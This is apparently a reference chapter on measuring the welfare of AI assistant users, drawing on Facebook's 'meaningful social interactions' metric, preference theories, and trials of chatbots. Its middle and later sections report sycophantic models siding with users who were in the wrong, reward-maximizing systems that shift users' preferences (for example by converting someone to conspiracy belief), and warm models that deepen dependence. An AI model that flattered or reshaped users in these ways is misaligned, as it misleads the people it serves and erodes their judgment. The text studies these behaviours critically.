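In January 2018 Facebook, now called Meta, changed how it ranked posts in the News Feed, the stream a user sees on opening the site. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said he was changing product teams' goal from focusing on relevant content to helping people have more "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. He cited research suggesting that contact with people we care about is better for well-being than passively watching videos, and said he expected time on Facebook and some measures of engagement to fall. In *Bringing People Closer Together* (Mosseri, 2018), the head of News Feed promised more posts that start conversations between friends and said that goading people into commenting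 wouldn't count.

Facebook also had a commercial reason to act. Likes, comments and reshares fell through 2017, according to internal documents described in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), and some staff feared that people would eventually stop using the site. In a training video, an employee said the company had both an ethical duty and a business reason to act, since people would probably leave an app that was bad for them.

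Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* reports that Facebook staff had little more than a month to choose the weights. They asked more than 69,000 people in five countries which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. They also used the results of experiments that gave some posts extra likes or comments to predict how many more posts people would write. Unlike the surveys, the experiments were evidence of what keeps users posting rather than what they value, and keeping them posting was one of Facebook's own problems.

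On the resulting scale, a like was worth 1 point, a reaction emoji or a plain reshare 5, and a "significant" comment, which needed about five different words, 30. Facebook could then multiply the total by a figure for the closeness of the people involved, such as 0.3 for strangers. The formula did not distinguish good conversations from bad ones. Suppose a photograph of a new baby gets 100 likes from friends, with no reduction, for 100 points. Twenty significant comments in an argument between strangers would earn 20 × 30 × 0.3, or 180 points.

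After the change, the head of BuzzFeed, an online publisher, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were spreading while BuzzFeed's articles on self-care and animals struggled. BuzzFeed stood to lose traffic, but Facebook's own data scientists shared some of his concerns. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from 50% negative to 80% negative. This was the Goodhart effect, with outsiders gaming a measure that Facebook had set.

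Time spent on Facebook fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but the decline in comments slowed, and the number of people using Facebook each day mostly rose in tests. Metz cites a 2019 internal note that also credits MSI with increasing revenue and time spent looking at the News Feed. But Facebook's repeated surveys of users in the summer of 2018 found that many thought their feeds had got worse.

Facebook also changed the measure in some countries. In April 2018 staff found that relying on MSI was hurting daily use on Android phones in India. By the end of September, Facebook had identified 11 countries where it combined MSI with "appropriate amounts of video", even though Zuckerberg had contrasted passive video with meaningful contact. The note gave the number of users as the reason, though there may have been a better one, since people in some countries use Facebook more for news than for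 keeping up with friends. Metz reports that by early 2019 the ranking staff had decided that pursuing MSI no longer worked as a way to increase visits.

Facebook revised the point value of emojis in its formula several times. A 2019 proposal to reduce it failed at the last moment, according to The Hill's *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show*. In 2020 Facebook lowered the angry emoji to 1.5 points and later planned to make it worth nothing. Staff had asked the communications team whether 0 or 0.5 would be more "externally defendable". Zero was probably also better for users, but that isn't the reason given in the document.

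Facebook rejected the charge of bad faith. In FOX Business's *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*, a spokesperson said that the goal of the Meaningful Social Interactions (MSI) change was the one in its name, and that political divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. The company told Metz that MSI was no "sea change", that it was based on substantial research, and that Facebook had run three tests before launch. In written answers to the Senate, Facebook (2021) said that it wouldn't regard a team as successful if its changes increased both engagement and problematic content. Clegg (2021), in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, argued that a company can decline a researcher's proposal because of its drawbacks without ignoring the research.

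Some of this is persuasive. In *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin list documents that include work on removing bullying and engagement bait from the metric, as an honest owner would. In spring 2020 Facebook also stopped boosting civic and health posts based on how far it expected people to reshare them. But when staff proposed extending that change, Zuckerberg said he wouldn't launch it if there was a "material tradeoff with MSI impact", according to an internal memo quoted by Hagey and Horwitz. He was willing to let MSI, a proxy for well-being, stop Facebook from fixing something that staff thought was harming people.

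A welfare measure can come to serve the company that sets it without anyone lying. Facebook had research supporting the idea that contact with friends is good for people, but its measure counted almost any kind of contact. Partnership on AI points out that Facebook never published an evaluation of whether the measure improved anyone's well-being, so that is still unclear.

### Five tests for a welfare measure

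The five tests below are this reference's own, based on the choices above and the Facebook case. They assess how easily the owner of a measure could skew it in its own favor.

1. How many free choices does the setter have? A choice is free if the company can make it after seeing the results and without anyone else's agreement. Facebook could alter every point value, the closeness multipliers and the length of a "significant" comment. Fixing the rules in advance removes some of this freedom, though it also makes a gamed measure slower to repair.

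2. Can the score rise while use and revenue fall? If it can't, the company will never have to choose between its welfare score and its income, and nobody can tell which of them it is pursuing. Weekly return fails outright. MSI could rise while time on the site fell, but that is only a partial pass, since Facebook gained daily users and revenue.

3. Can the company raise the score by changing the user's wants or expectations and not her life? An assistant could teach Ruth to want nightly reassurance and then supply it. In a 28-day trial, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) assigned people topics for daily conversations with ChatGPT and asked before and after whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues. Emotional support from the chatbot shifted people's preferences even when they hadn't chosen it. A measure based on those preferences would partly reflect the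 product's own influence.

4. Can the user see and correct it? Ruth should be able to find out that the company counted last night as a success, and to tell it that the night was a failure. Her correction has to change the score. Facebook asked users which interactions were meaningful to them, but it didn't ask whether meaningful interactions were the right thing to measure.

5. Can an outsider recompute it? This takes the formula, the data and a record of everyone the company left out. Conversations are private, so the outsider might have to be an auditor working under confidentiality. The public learned Facebook's point values only in 2021, after a former employee, Frances Haugen, disclosed internal documents.

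A failure on one test doesn't prove bad faith or make a measure useless. Almost any question about satisfaction will do poorly on the third test, because people's expectations affect their answers, but those answers may still be informative.

A measure can also pass all five and still be wrong about welfare. Suppose a company judges its assistant by how many users sleep between seven and nine hours a night. It publishes the formula, fixes it in advance, and lets users check and correct their sleep records. The score could rise as people put down their phones. Changing what users want from sleep wouldn't raise it unless they also slept differently, and an auditor could repeat the calculation. But Ruth could sleep eight hours every night, and so count as doing well, while still being wrong about whether the man loves her.

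## Should an assistant simply give users what they prefer?

A company could avoid choosing a theory of the good life by giving each user whatever she prefers. The assistant would give Ruth reassurance or a blunt opinion about the man, depending on which she wanted.

One argument for giving users what they prefer is that people know their own lives best. Ruth's assistant sees only the messages she copies into it. She knows how the man behaves when they meet, what else has happened that week and how much bad news she can take. She also lives with the consequences of any mistake, so she has a reason to notice it. John Stuart Mill defended individual liberty partly on these grounds in *On Liberty* (1859).

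People can reasonably disagree about what makes a life good. A nun and a professional poker player may both live well by their own standards, and a company that scored everyone against the same list of criteria would probably have to favor one person's standards over the other's.

The argument most relevant to companies is that having to answer to users' preferences limits a company's power. The company then can't count something as good for users just because it is good for business. If it gives a user an answer she dislikes and calls this personal growth, she can cite her own choice as evidence against that claim.

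A company that infers preferences from what users will pay for gives more weight to its wealthier users. Economists, who turned to preferences partly because pleasure is hard to compare between people, ran into the same problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice*, without such comparisons John Hicks, Nicholas Kaldor and others had only the Pareto principle, on which a change is an improvement if it is better for everyone concerned. Most policies hurt somebody, so the principle can't rank them. In 1939 Kaldor and Hicks proposed asking whether the winners could compensate the losers, but such tests tend to favour the rich, who can pay more for what they want.

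### Revealed, stated and informed preferences

Revealed preferences are the ones an observer infers from a person's choices. A company computes them from its logs, which record which of two answers a user picked and whether she came back the next day. Stated preferences are the ones she reports when asked, though the company writes the question and decides when to ask it. Informed or idealized preferences are the ones she would have if she knew the relevant facts and had thought them through. Nobody can observe these, so the company has to estimate them, probably with another model.

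The three can differ for the same person in the same week. Ruth picks the reassuring answer every night. On Sunday morning she might tell a survey that she wants honest advice. If she knew the man had lost interest, she might not want to discuss him at all.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) also separates preferences about one's own welfare from preferences about what is best overall. Suppose a company asks users whether they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted short stories. Most might say yes, and some of them might still think, all things considered, that the company shouldn't offer it. People can also prefer something that doesn't benefit them. If Ruth wants to spend her holiday nursing her mother, an assistant that helps her satisfies her preference but may not make Ruth's own life better.

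Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that the people who rate answers for a developer usually judge whether the answers are helpful, harmless or truthful. These raters are applying a standard that somebody else chose, so much of the data behind today's assistants doesn't record users' preferences. Even so, developers often describe the result as alignment with human preferences.

### What people preferred in the sycophancy experiments

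Giving people what they choose is good for them only if they tend to choose well. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Myra Cheng and colleagues at Stanford, *Science*, March 2026) reports experiments that cast doubt on whether they do in matters of personal conflict.

The team first tested 11 models on 11,587 requests and statements. The models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. The tests included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases.

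Three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States then measured how such answers affect readers. In two, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four disputes from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their behaviour. One of the two also varied how warm and human the reply sounded, and the other varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it.

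In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds. According to the 2025 preprint, the researchers recruited 1,713 people and screened out 881 who couldn't recall a conflict very similar to one of four examples. The researchers told the model to treat the participant's actions either as reasonable and morally acceptable or as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. The agreeable version endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do.

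The table shows how much higher or lower participants scored on 1-to-7 scales after a sycophantic reply than after a critical one.

| Experiment | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, tone varied (804 people) | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
| Imagined dispute, source varied (801 people) | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
| Real conflict, live chat (800 people) | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

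Participants' letters to the other person showed the same pattern. Of those who had read criticism, 75% apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an endorsement. A friendly tone made no significant difference to these judgments. People trusted a reply less if they thought an AI had written it, but the reply influenced them just as much.

Participants nevertheless preferred the sycophantic replies, rating their quality about 9% to 15% higher. In the live chat, they were also 13% more likely to say they would use the model again for similar questions. "Dependence" in the title refers to this stated intention, since the researchers didn't track anyone's later use.

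The experiments had no neutral condition, partly because people often read neutral replies as approval. The differences therefore combine the effect of flattery with the effect of criticism. In the live chat, the critical model condemned people whatever they had done, even though some may have been in the right. The study also measured what people intended to do after a single session, not whether any relationship got worse.

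There is also a philosophical gap, because an apology benefits the person who receives it, and somebody who doesn't want to apologize may lose nothing by her own standards by not apologizing. On a preference theory of welfare, these participants might have got what they wanted.

A participant might object, without relying on a rival theory of welfare, that she asked for an outside opinion and didn't get one. Participants often described the sycophantic model as "objective", "fair" or "honest". Anyone who wanted an independent view had an unsatisfied preference and didn't know it. Participants also gave their ratings before the researchers told them that the model had been instructed to agree. Ratings given afterwards would have been closer to informed preferences.

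### Can anyone recover a person's true preferences?

If people choose badly because they have made a mistake, a company might try to work out what they would have chosen without it. Economists have long attempted this in a field called behavioural welfare economics. They start from evidence that people's choices vary with the order of the options, the wording or momentary temptation, and try to decide which choices should count.

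In 2009, the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed an influential method for ranking options using a person's choices across many situations. One option ranks above another if she never picks the second when the first is available. Where her choices conflict, the options stay unranked. The analyst may discard choices made under a demonstrable misunderstanding, such as when an American visitor to London steps in front of a car because she looked left for traffic that was coming from the right.

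The method is cautious, and in Ruth's case it gives no answer. She picks reassurance at ten in the evening and frankness on Sunday morning. To rank the two, somebody has to discard either her evening choices or her Sunday ones. She may be lonelier in the evening, but loneliness isn't a misunderstanding like the tourist's. Weakness of will raises the same difficulty, since a person can know all the facts about cigarettes and still smoke.

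In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) object to the broader project of "purifying" preferences, in which economists treat departures from standard rational choice as errors and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen had she reasoned correctly. They argue that this assumes a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. That agent might not exist. Suppose a cafeteria customer takes cake when the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is. Knowing every calorie count and making no error of logic wouldn't settle which she really prefers. She may have no preference that is independent of the display.

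*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by replacing procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, with structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. On the structural account, purified preferences needn't already exist in an agent inside her. But attitudes can often be made to fit in more than one way. For example, Ruth could either stop wanting nightly reassurance or stop minding that she wants it.

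*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* sorts approaches by the principle they use to infer welfare from behaviour. Some require that what is good for a person not vary with context, while others require consumer sovereignty, meaning that she decides what is good for her. If her choices vary with context, a company that wants one stable ranking of her options has to overrule some of those choices.

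AI developers commonly model choices with Boltzmann rationality, which makes the probability of a choice proportional to exp(β*U*), where *U* is the option's expected utility and β is how reliably the person picks what is better for her. Suppose Ruth picks the reassuring answer over the frank one nine times in ten. If β is 1, the reassuring answer is worth ln 9, or about 2.2 units, more to her than the frank one. If β is 0.5, it is worth 4.4 more. If β is −1, she reliably picks what is worse for her, and the frank answer is worth 2.2 more. All three explanations fit her choices perfectly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that even a bias towards simpler explanations can't rule out the one with negative β. Ruth's choices therefore can't show how often she is wrong, and the company has to supply its own theory of her mistakes.

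### Preferences that have adapted

Some preferences are suspect because of how a person formed them, even if she has made no error. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discussed the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. A person forms this kind of adaptive preference without realizing it. Elster distinguished it from deliberately learning to want what one can have, and from discovering through experience that one likes it.

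The economist Amartya Sen warned that people who have been poor or subordinate all their lives may learn to want little. A measure of welfare that counts satisfied desires will then understate their deprivation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that when preferences adapt to an oppressive or addictive environment, the new ones are no better informed than the old, so an assistant can't correct them just by supplying facts.

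Almost everyone adapts their preferences to their circumstances, so an observer can dismiss any preference he dislikes as adaptive, as some have done with disabled people's reports that their lives are good. The American philosopher Serene Khader narrowed the concept in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011). She applies it only to preferences that conflict with a person's basic flourishing, that formed under conditions bad for flourishing, and that the person would probably give up under better ones. Having such a preference doesn't make someone incompetent or cast doubt on her other choices. A woman who accepts an unfair bargain may have seen that her alternatives are worse. Khader wants outsiders who suspect a preference is adaptive to talk with the person and improve her options rather than decide for her.

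At first Ruth wanted the man to say whether they were a couple. After five months she says she no longer minds. She may have discovered that labels don't matter to her, or she may have given up on something she can't get. The assistant can't tell which from her nightly question. It could follow Khader's advice by asking what she would want if the man were willing to commit, and leave the conclusion to her.

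### Preferences that the assistant changes

An assistant can change what its users want. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, warns that a system can become highly effective at satisfying wants it helped create.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models mathematically how a system's actions can change a person's preferences. It starts from a Markov decision process, a standard model in which a system acts step by step, each action affects what happens next, and a reward function scores every step. The reward function normally stays fixed. In the paper's version, the person has several possible states of mind, each with its own reward function, and the system's actions can move her from one to another.

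In the paper's main example, an AI system can show a man named Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Seeing one turns him into a believer, and being left alone turns him back. As a non-believer, Bob scores being left alone at 10 and seeing a conspiracy theory at −100. As a believer, he scores seeing one at 100 and being left alone at −100. The totals over five steps depend on which set of scores is used.

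| Who scores the five steps | Always leave him alone | Always show conspiracies |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is at each step | 50 | 300 |
| Bob as he was at the start | 50 | −500 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 50 | 500 |

If the system maximizes the sum of Bob's scores across all steps, converting him loses 100 on the first exposure and gains 100 on every later one. Over *H* steps the total is 100*H* − 200, compared with 10*H* for leaving him alone. Converting him gives the higher total once *H* reaches 3, so the system would do it even without any intention to manipulate him.

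Carroll and colleagues argue that recommendation systems trained on engagement resemble the first row. The usual training on human feedback resembles the last row, because people judge an answer after it has influenced them. Such training can therefore reward flattery or sounding authoritative.

Scoring by the original Bob can preserve harmful beliefs, though it seems safer. If Bob already believes in conspiracies when the company learns his preferences, the system will keep him a believer. A therapy chatbot that learned a patient's wishes at the start might go on encouraging unhealthy thoughts that he would otherwise have questioned. The rule can also push someone into a life he will hate. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he is miserable once he becomes one. A system that serves his original ambition would keep him writing poetry despite his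 misery.

The model has no common unit for comparing ordinary Bob's scores with believing Bob's, and Carroll and colleagues doubt that a technique for learning rewards could supply one. Someone who finds Bob's numbers arbitrary could argue that ordinary Bob should score conversion at −1,000 if he detests the idea, but believing Bob could then raise his own score to match.

A second example has the same numbers. When Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, she doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise, but once she has exercised she is glad of nudges. Many people would approve of nudging Diana and disapprove of converting Bob. A formula that uses only the numbers can't distinguish the two cases, so somebody has to make a judgment about exercise and conspiracy theories.

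Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules, and each either rewards undesirable influence in some cases or is too cautious to be practical. The most cautious rule permits a course of action only if every version of the person prefers it to the system doing nothing. For both Bob and Diana, the only option it permits is doing nothing. Training on longer-term outcomes doesn't fully solve the problem either. It can discourage clickbait, which users come to resent, but it also gives a system more time to increase its reward by changing users.

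### Who corrects the preferences?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that preferences are the wrong target for a general assistant. People construct their preferences from values and reasons, and a single preference score leaves those reasons out. This does little harm when someone is buying groceries or planning a trip, since she can usually say how much she would pay for more comfort. It matters more when an assistant advises her for years. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) adds that models built on preferences can't easily distinguish genuine progress from arbitrary change. For example, Ruth might stop asking for frank advice because she has made up her mind or because the assistant has taught her to dread it, and her preferences would change in the same way in either case.

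Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose replacing preferences with the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant admits that it is unsure what the user wants, and doesn't pretend that a hard choice has one best answer. It respects the values behind her requests and lets those values change without manipulating her. It also takes other people into account, so it might try to dissuade an angry user from hurting someone. Everyone with a stake would negotiate the details of this ideal.

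*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) argues that developers should put a non-negotiable objective floor first, and accepts that this would rule out "a vast array of actual human preferences". It warns that in a negotiation, people with harmful values would write those values into the agreement.

One objection is that every correction gives discretion to whoever makes it. Somebody has to decide where persuasion becomes manipulation, which of Ruth's values lie behind her question, and what belongs in the floor. A company that profits from her visits could conclude that she comes every evening because companionship is one of her deepest values, and she would have trouble proving otherwise.

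This is a good reason to distrust corrections, but uncorrected preferences aren't neutral. The company decides which buttons to show and which clicks to count, and its assistant may have helped form the preferences it then obeys. Some corrections also leave much more of the decision to the user than others. If the assistant tells Ruth that it can't know what the man is thinking, it corrects a factual mistake and she still decides what to do. But it makes the decision for her if it infers that a wiser Ruth would leave him and starts steering her towards that.

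### Raw and idealized preferences on the five tests

Raw preferences (revealed or stated) leave the company a moderate number of free choices. It picks which behaviour to count or which question to ask, but it can fix these in advance. Whether the score can rise while revenue falls depends on the kind of preference. A count of return visits can't rise while visits fall, but a survey score can rise when the company helps Ruth use the assistant less, if she says that is what she wants. Raw preferences fail badly on the question of changing the user, as Bob's case shows. They do better on correction and outside checking, because Ruth can withdraw a thumbs-up if the company lets her, and an auditor with the logs can recount the votes.

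Idealized preferences have almost the opposite strengths and weaknesses. A score based on them could easily rise while revenue falls, because a well-informed Ruth might want to close the app. They also offer some protection against changing the user, provided the company doesn't estimate them from choices that its assistant has already shaped. But the company has enormous freedom in defining them. It decides which facts the imaginary Ruth knows, how long she reflects and what mood she is in. An auditor can rerun the company's model and get the same output, but can't check it against a fully informed Ruth, because she doesn't exist. The worst problem is that the actual Ruth has no good way to correct the model. If she objects, the company can attribute her objection to the confusion it claims to have removed. If it gives her the last word instead, it has gone back to stated preferences.

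A company could improve that last option by asking under better conditions. It could tell Ruth plainly what the assistant can't know, wait for a calm moment, and ask what help she wants over the next month. She might say she wants to talk about the man no more than once a week. This would be a real answer that she could see and change, and it would concern a whole stretch of her life, as Parfit's global preferences do.

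The difficulty comes on Thursday night, when Ruth asks the assistant to ignore the limit. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar user, Alice, who tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later asks it to order some. They don't think there is a general answer to whether it should follow her earlier or later request. Ruth could settle part of the question on Sunday by choosing how hard the limit should be to lift, for example by making herself wait a day.

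## Would asking people how their lives are going work better?

Asking Ruth what help she wants is still asking her about the assistant. A company could instead ask about her life, for example how she has felt this week or whether she has people to turn to. If users of one version of an assistant are doing better after six months than users of another, the company has evidence of benefit that doesn't depend on whether anyone enjoyed the chats.

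### Four ways to ask

Psychologists have developed many instruments for this, which are sets of questions with fixed wording and scoring. The simplest record momentary affect, or how someone feels right now. On a typical item, people mark how pleasant they feel on a line from 0 to 100. If Ruth marks 45 before a chat and 60 after it, her score for that chat is +15.

The Satisfaction with Life Scale, which the psychologist Ed Diener and colleagues published in 1985, has five statements, such as "In most ways my life is close to my ideal". People rate each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The total runs from 5 to 35, and 20 is neutral. People judge their lives against their own ideals, so two people who want very different lives can both score 30.

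Julie Butler and Margaret Kern's PERMA Profiler (2016) has 23 questions, which people answer from 0 to 10. PERMA stands for positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. Each element has three questions, such as "To what extent do you feel loved?", and its score is their average. The overall score averages these 15 answers and one about general happiness. A separate question about loneliness doesn't count towards the overall score, so a company could report that score without mentioning that its users had become lonelier.

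A WELLBY, or well-being-adjusted life year, is one point of life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10, for one person for one year. British surveys ask, "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?" If an assistant raised Ruth's answer from 6 to 6.5 for six months, it would produce 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 WELLBYs. The British Treasury has accepted the unit for judging public spending since 2021. It isn't obvious that a step from 2 to 3 is worth as much as a step from 8 to 9, or that Ruth's 6 means the same as her neighbour's, but adding WELLBYs across people assumes both.

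Choosing between these instruments partly means choosing between theories of welfare. Measuring momentary affect fits hedonism, while the Satisfaction with Life Scale is closer to a desire theory because people judge their lives by their own standards. The PERMA Profiler resembles an objective list theory, though it records whether Ruth feels loved rather than whether she is loved.

Self-reports carry information, even though they are subjective. Caspar Kaiser and Andrew Oswald showed in 2022 that people's numerical ratings of their jobs, homes and relationships predict whether they later leave them, which arbitrary numbers wouldn't do.

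### Getting used to things, and changing the scale

People adapt to much of what happens to them. In a 1978 study, Philip Brickman and colleagues found that 22 lottery winners were hardly happier than 22 people from the same areas who hadn't won. Some also use adaptation to explain why many disabled people rate their lives highly, though disability advocates dispute this. Because people adapt, a company's survey results can depend on when it asks. If an assistant lifts people's mood for two weeks and then does nothing more for them, a survey in the second week would miss the fading.

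Response shift is a different problem, in which a person changes how she uses the scale. Health researchers distinguish three forms. Her standards may change, so that a 7 now means what a 5 used to mean. She may give some parts of life more weight than before. Or she may come to understand the question differently, for instance by counting an assistant among the "others" who support her.

Suppose Ruth rates her life 6 in January and 6 again in June. In June she is also asked to re-rate January, and she says 4. Researchers call this second rating of January a then-test. If her standards have risen, her life has improved by two points, which the original ratings didn't show. But she may be misremembering January, since people who expect to have made progress tend to recall a worse starting point. A company that ran a then-test could therefore justify reporting a gain of either zero or two points.

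A randomized trial solves only part of this. If everyone's standards drift over a semester, comparing against the control group cancels that out, but it can't cancel drift that the assistant causes. If the assistant tells Ruth night after night that most relationships are uncertain at five months, she may start to rate hers more generously than someone in the control group with the same relationship would. Some of that change could be wisdom, but her score would go up whether or not it was.

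### A mode trained on how things turn out

In *Position*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Ashton Anderson, Harsh Kumar, Louis Tay and Karina Vold propose that every provider offer at least one opt-in mode trained for long-term well-being. The ordinary assistant would remain for coding, summaries and other work whose quality people can judge immediately. They define well-being as how far an interaction supports a person's functioning and life outcomes over time, such as less regret, more accurate beliefs or progress towards their goals. They point out that a workout can be good for an athlete even when it is painful.

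Anderson and colleagues' main example is close to Ruth's case. A user keeps asking about ambiguous romantic signals, and the assistant keeps answering that the other person is probably just busy. No single answer is wrong, but weeks of them can delay an honest look at the situation, and a rater who sees one answer at a time will never penalize the pattern. The paper describes three ways to build a training signal that would penalize it.

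The cheapest method is to score each reply for behaviour that psychologists link to well-being. A good reply would help the user live with uncertainty rather than settle the question too early, invite her to see the other person's side, and comfort her without endorsing her reading of events. A developer can score replies this way immediately, but someone first has to show that such replies lead to better lives.

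The second is to train a value model, which predicts from an unfinished conversation how things will eventually turn out. Suppose it predicts that Ruth's clarity about the relationship will be 5 out of 10. The assistant admits that it can't know what the man thinks, and the prediction rises to 6. It then helps her draft a question to him, and the prediction rises to 7. The developer can reward each reply for the 1-point rise without waiting eight weeks for the outcome. The rewards add up to the last prediction minus the first, so taking longer to reach the same prediction earns nothing extra. When the rewards follow the formula for potential-based shaping, they speed up learning without changing which behaviour scores best overall. They also can't fix a badly chosen goal, so if the company had defined a good outcome as satisfaction with the assistant, the same method would train the assistant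 to increase that satisfaction.

The most demanding option is to compare whole conversations and prefer those that left the user with more clarity or less regret. The developer then doesn't have to work out which reply produced the result, but it has to follow users for weeks to collect the labels.

The obvious worry is paternalism. *Position* answers that the user would choose the assistant's role: a concierge who does what she asks, a collaborator who thinks with her, or a coach who challenges her. When the assistant pushed back, it would briefly explain why, citing her stated goals, and she could overrule it or switch modes. Anderson and colleagues concede that defaults and labels would still steer people, and they want those audited too. This answers the charge of coercion well, but it is weaker as a remedy because someone who wants reassurance has little reason to pick the coach. In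 the sycophancy experiments, people rated the flattering assistant higher.

On privacy, they propose collecting as little data as possible, only from people who agree, and designing the system to protect those people. They add that companies already shape people's long-term outcomes by training on engagement, without any audit. That is true, but people's answers about their lives would be more intimate than their clicks. An advertiser would value knowing when Ruth is lonely, for example. As a safeguard, an outside body could run the follow-ups and give the company only averages.

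Critics also doubt that the measurement is feasible, since follow-up answers are sparse, noisy and slow. A large company should still be able to collect enough of them. Life-satisfaction answers on a 0-to-10 scale typically have a standard deviation of about 2 points. By a common rule of thumb, a test with an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.1 points needs about 16 × (2/0.1)² = 6,400 respondents per version, and ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users. Nonresponse is a harder problem. If the people a version has hurt are the ones who ignore the survey, the results will make that version look better than it is, and a bigger sample won't correct the error.

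### Trials of ordinary assistants

Several research teams have asked people about their lives before and after they used an assistant. They mostly found small effects or no detectable effect, and different measures in the same study often gave conflicting results.

The clearest example comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. To vary how hard an assistant tries to form a relationship with its user while changing as little else as possible, they found a direction in the internal activations of Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model, that corresponds to behavior such as showing emotion, joking and claiming lived experience. Adding this "steering vector" makes the model warmer, and subtracting it makes the model more formal. The team made five versions of the model, with the vector's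 strength ranging from −1 to +1, and randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk with one of them for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed personal and emotional topics, and the rest discussed British policy.

The table compares the warm versions with the cold ones. The first five rows are in percentage points of the scale, and the last two are in standard deviations (SD).

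| What participants reported | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| How engaging the assistant was, after each chat | +7.4 |
| How helpful it was, after each chat | +0.2 (no clear difference) |
| How positive they felt, after each chat | +2.5 |
| Sadness when the conversations ended, each week | +6.0 |
| Wish to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 SD |
| Social health after four weeks | +0.04 SD (no clear difference) |

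The two health scores combine established questionnaires on depression, anxiety, general well-being, loneliness and social ties. They show no benefit from warmth, although anyone who looked only at mood would conclude that warmth is good for people. Sadness at parting could count as a harm, or a marketing department could present it as proof of a meaningful bond.

The answer also depended on when people were asked. Warm versions led by 11 points on engagement in the first session but by only 4 in the twentieth, because people tired of them and slowly came to like the cold ones. The lift in mood also faded, while sadness at parting grew. Kirk and colleagues found that 23% of participants came to want the assistant more while liking it less. They estimate that giving people a warm version instead of a cold one leads one more person to develop this pattern for every 23 people, or for every 11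 if the conversations are also about personal matters. Attachment peaked at a moderate warmth of about +0.5, compared with about +0.28 for the median model released in 2025.

Participants who talked about personal matters for the month ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who talked about policy, by 0.06 SD. In a second study, 1,506 people had a single conversation and returned a month later. They were doing about as well as the people who had a month of personal chats, and worse than those who had a month of policy chats. The comparison between the studies wasn't randomized, but it suggests that the personal chats took up time people could have spent on something more useful, rather than doing damage.

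In the trial of personal advice from GPT-4o by Luettgau and colleagues, 75% of participants followed the advice. A control group spent their 20 minutes talking with the model about hobbies instead. The eight advice groups differed in how much safety guidance the model had, whether it gave concrete steps, and whether it knew personal details about the user. The team combined ten instruments into one well-being score. Right after the chat, people who had received advice scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group. Two to three weeks later the difference was 0.02, too small to distinguish from zero. Between 6% and 8% of people in each group crossed a clinical threshold for depression or anxiety, so the average wasn't hiding an unusual number of people who did badly after getting advice.

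The researchers also asked directly whether the advice had made people feel better. On a five-point scale, those who followed it answered about one point higher than those who didn't. The difference was the same for people given a tip about their hobby, which suggests that people who act on a suggestion also tend to say it helped. Without that comparison, a company could easily have reported the first result as a success. Since every group talked to the model, the trial can't show whether a chat is better than no chat.

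A smaller experiment did include people who had no chatbot. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes 296 first-semester university students who either texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI "friend" or wrote one sentence in a journal every day for two weeks. Only those who texted a person became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. Two weeks is short, and first-semester students are unusual because many people around them also want to make friends. Still, the comparison matters for Ruth, who no longer rings her friends.

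The month-long trial by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology compared text, a neutral voice and an engaging voice, each combined with personal, impersonal and free conversation. It measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* calls these "emotional well-being", though none of them is happiness or satisfaction with life. To OpenAI's credit, most of the measures are of harms a chatbot might do, but a study that looks only for harms can't show that anyone is better off.

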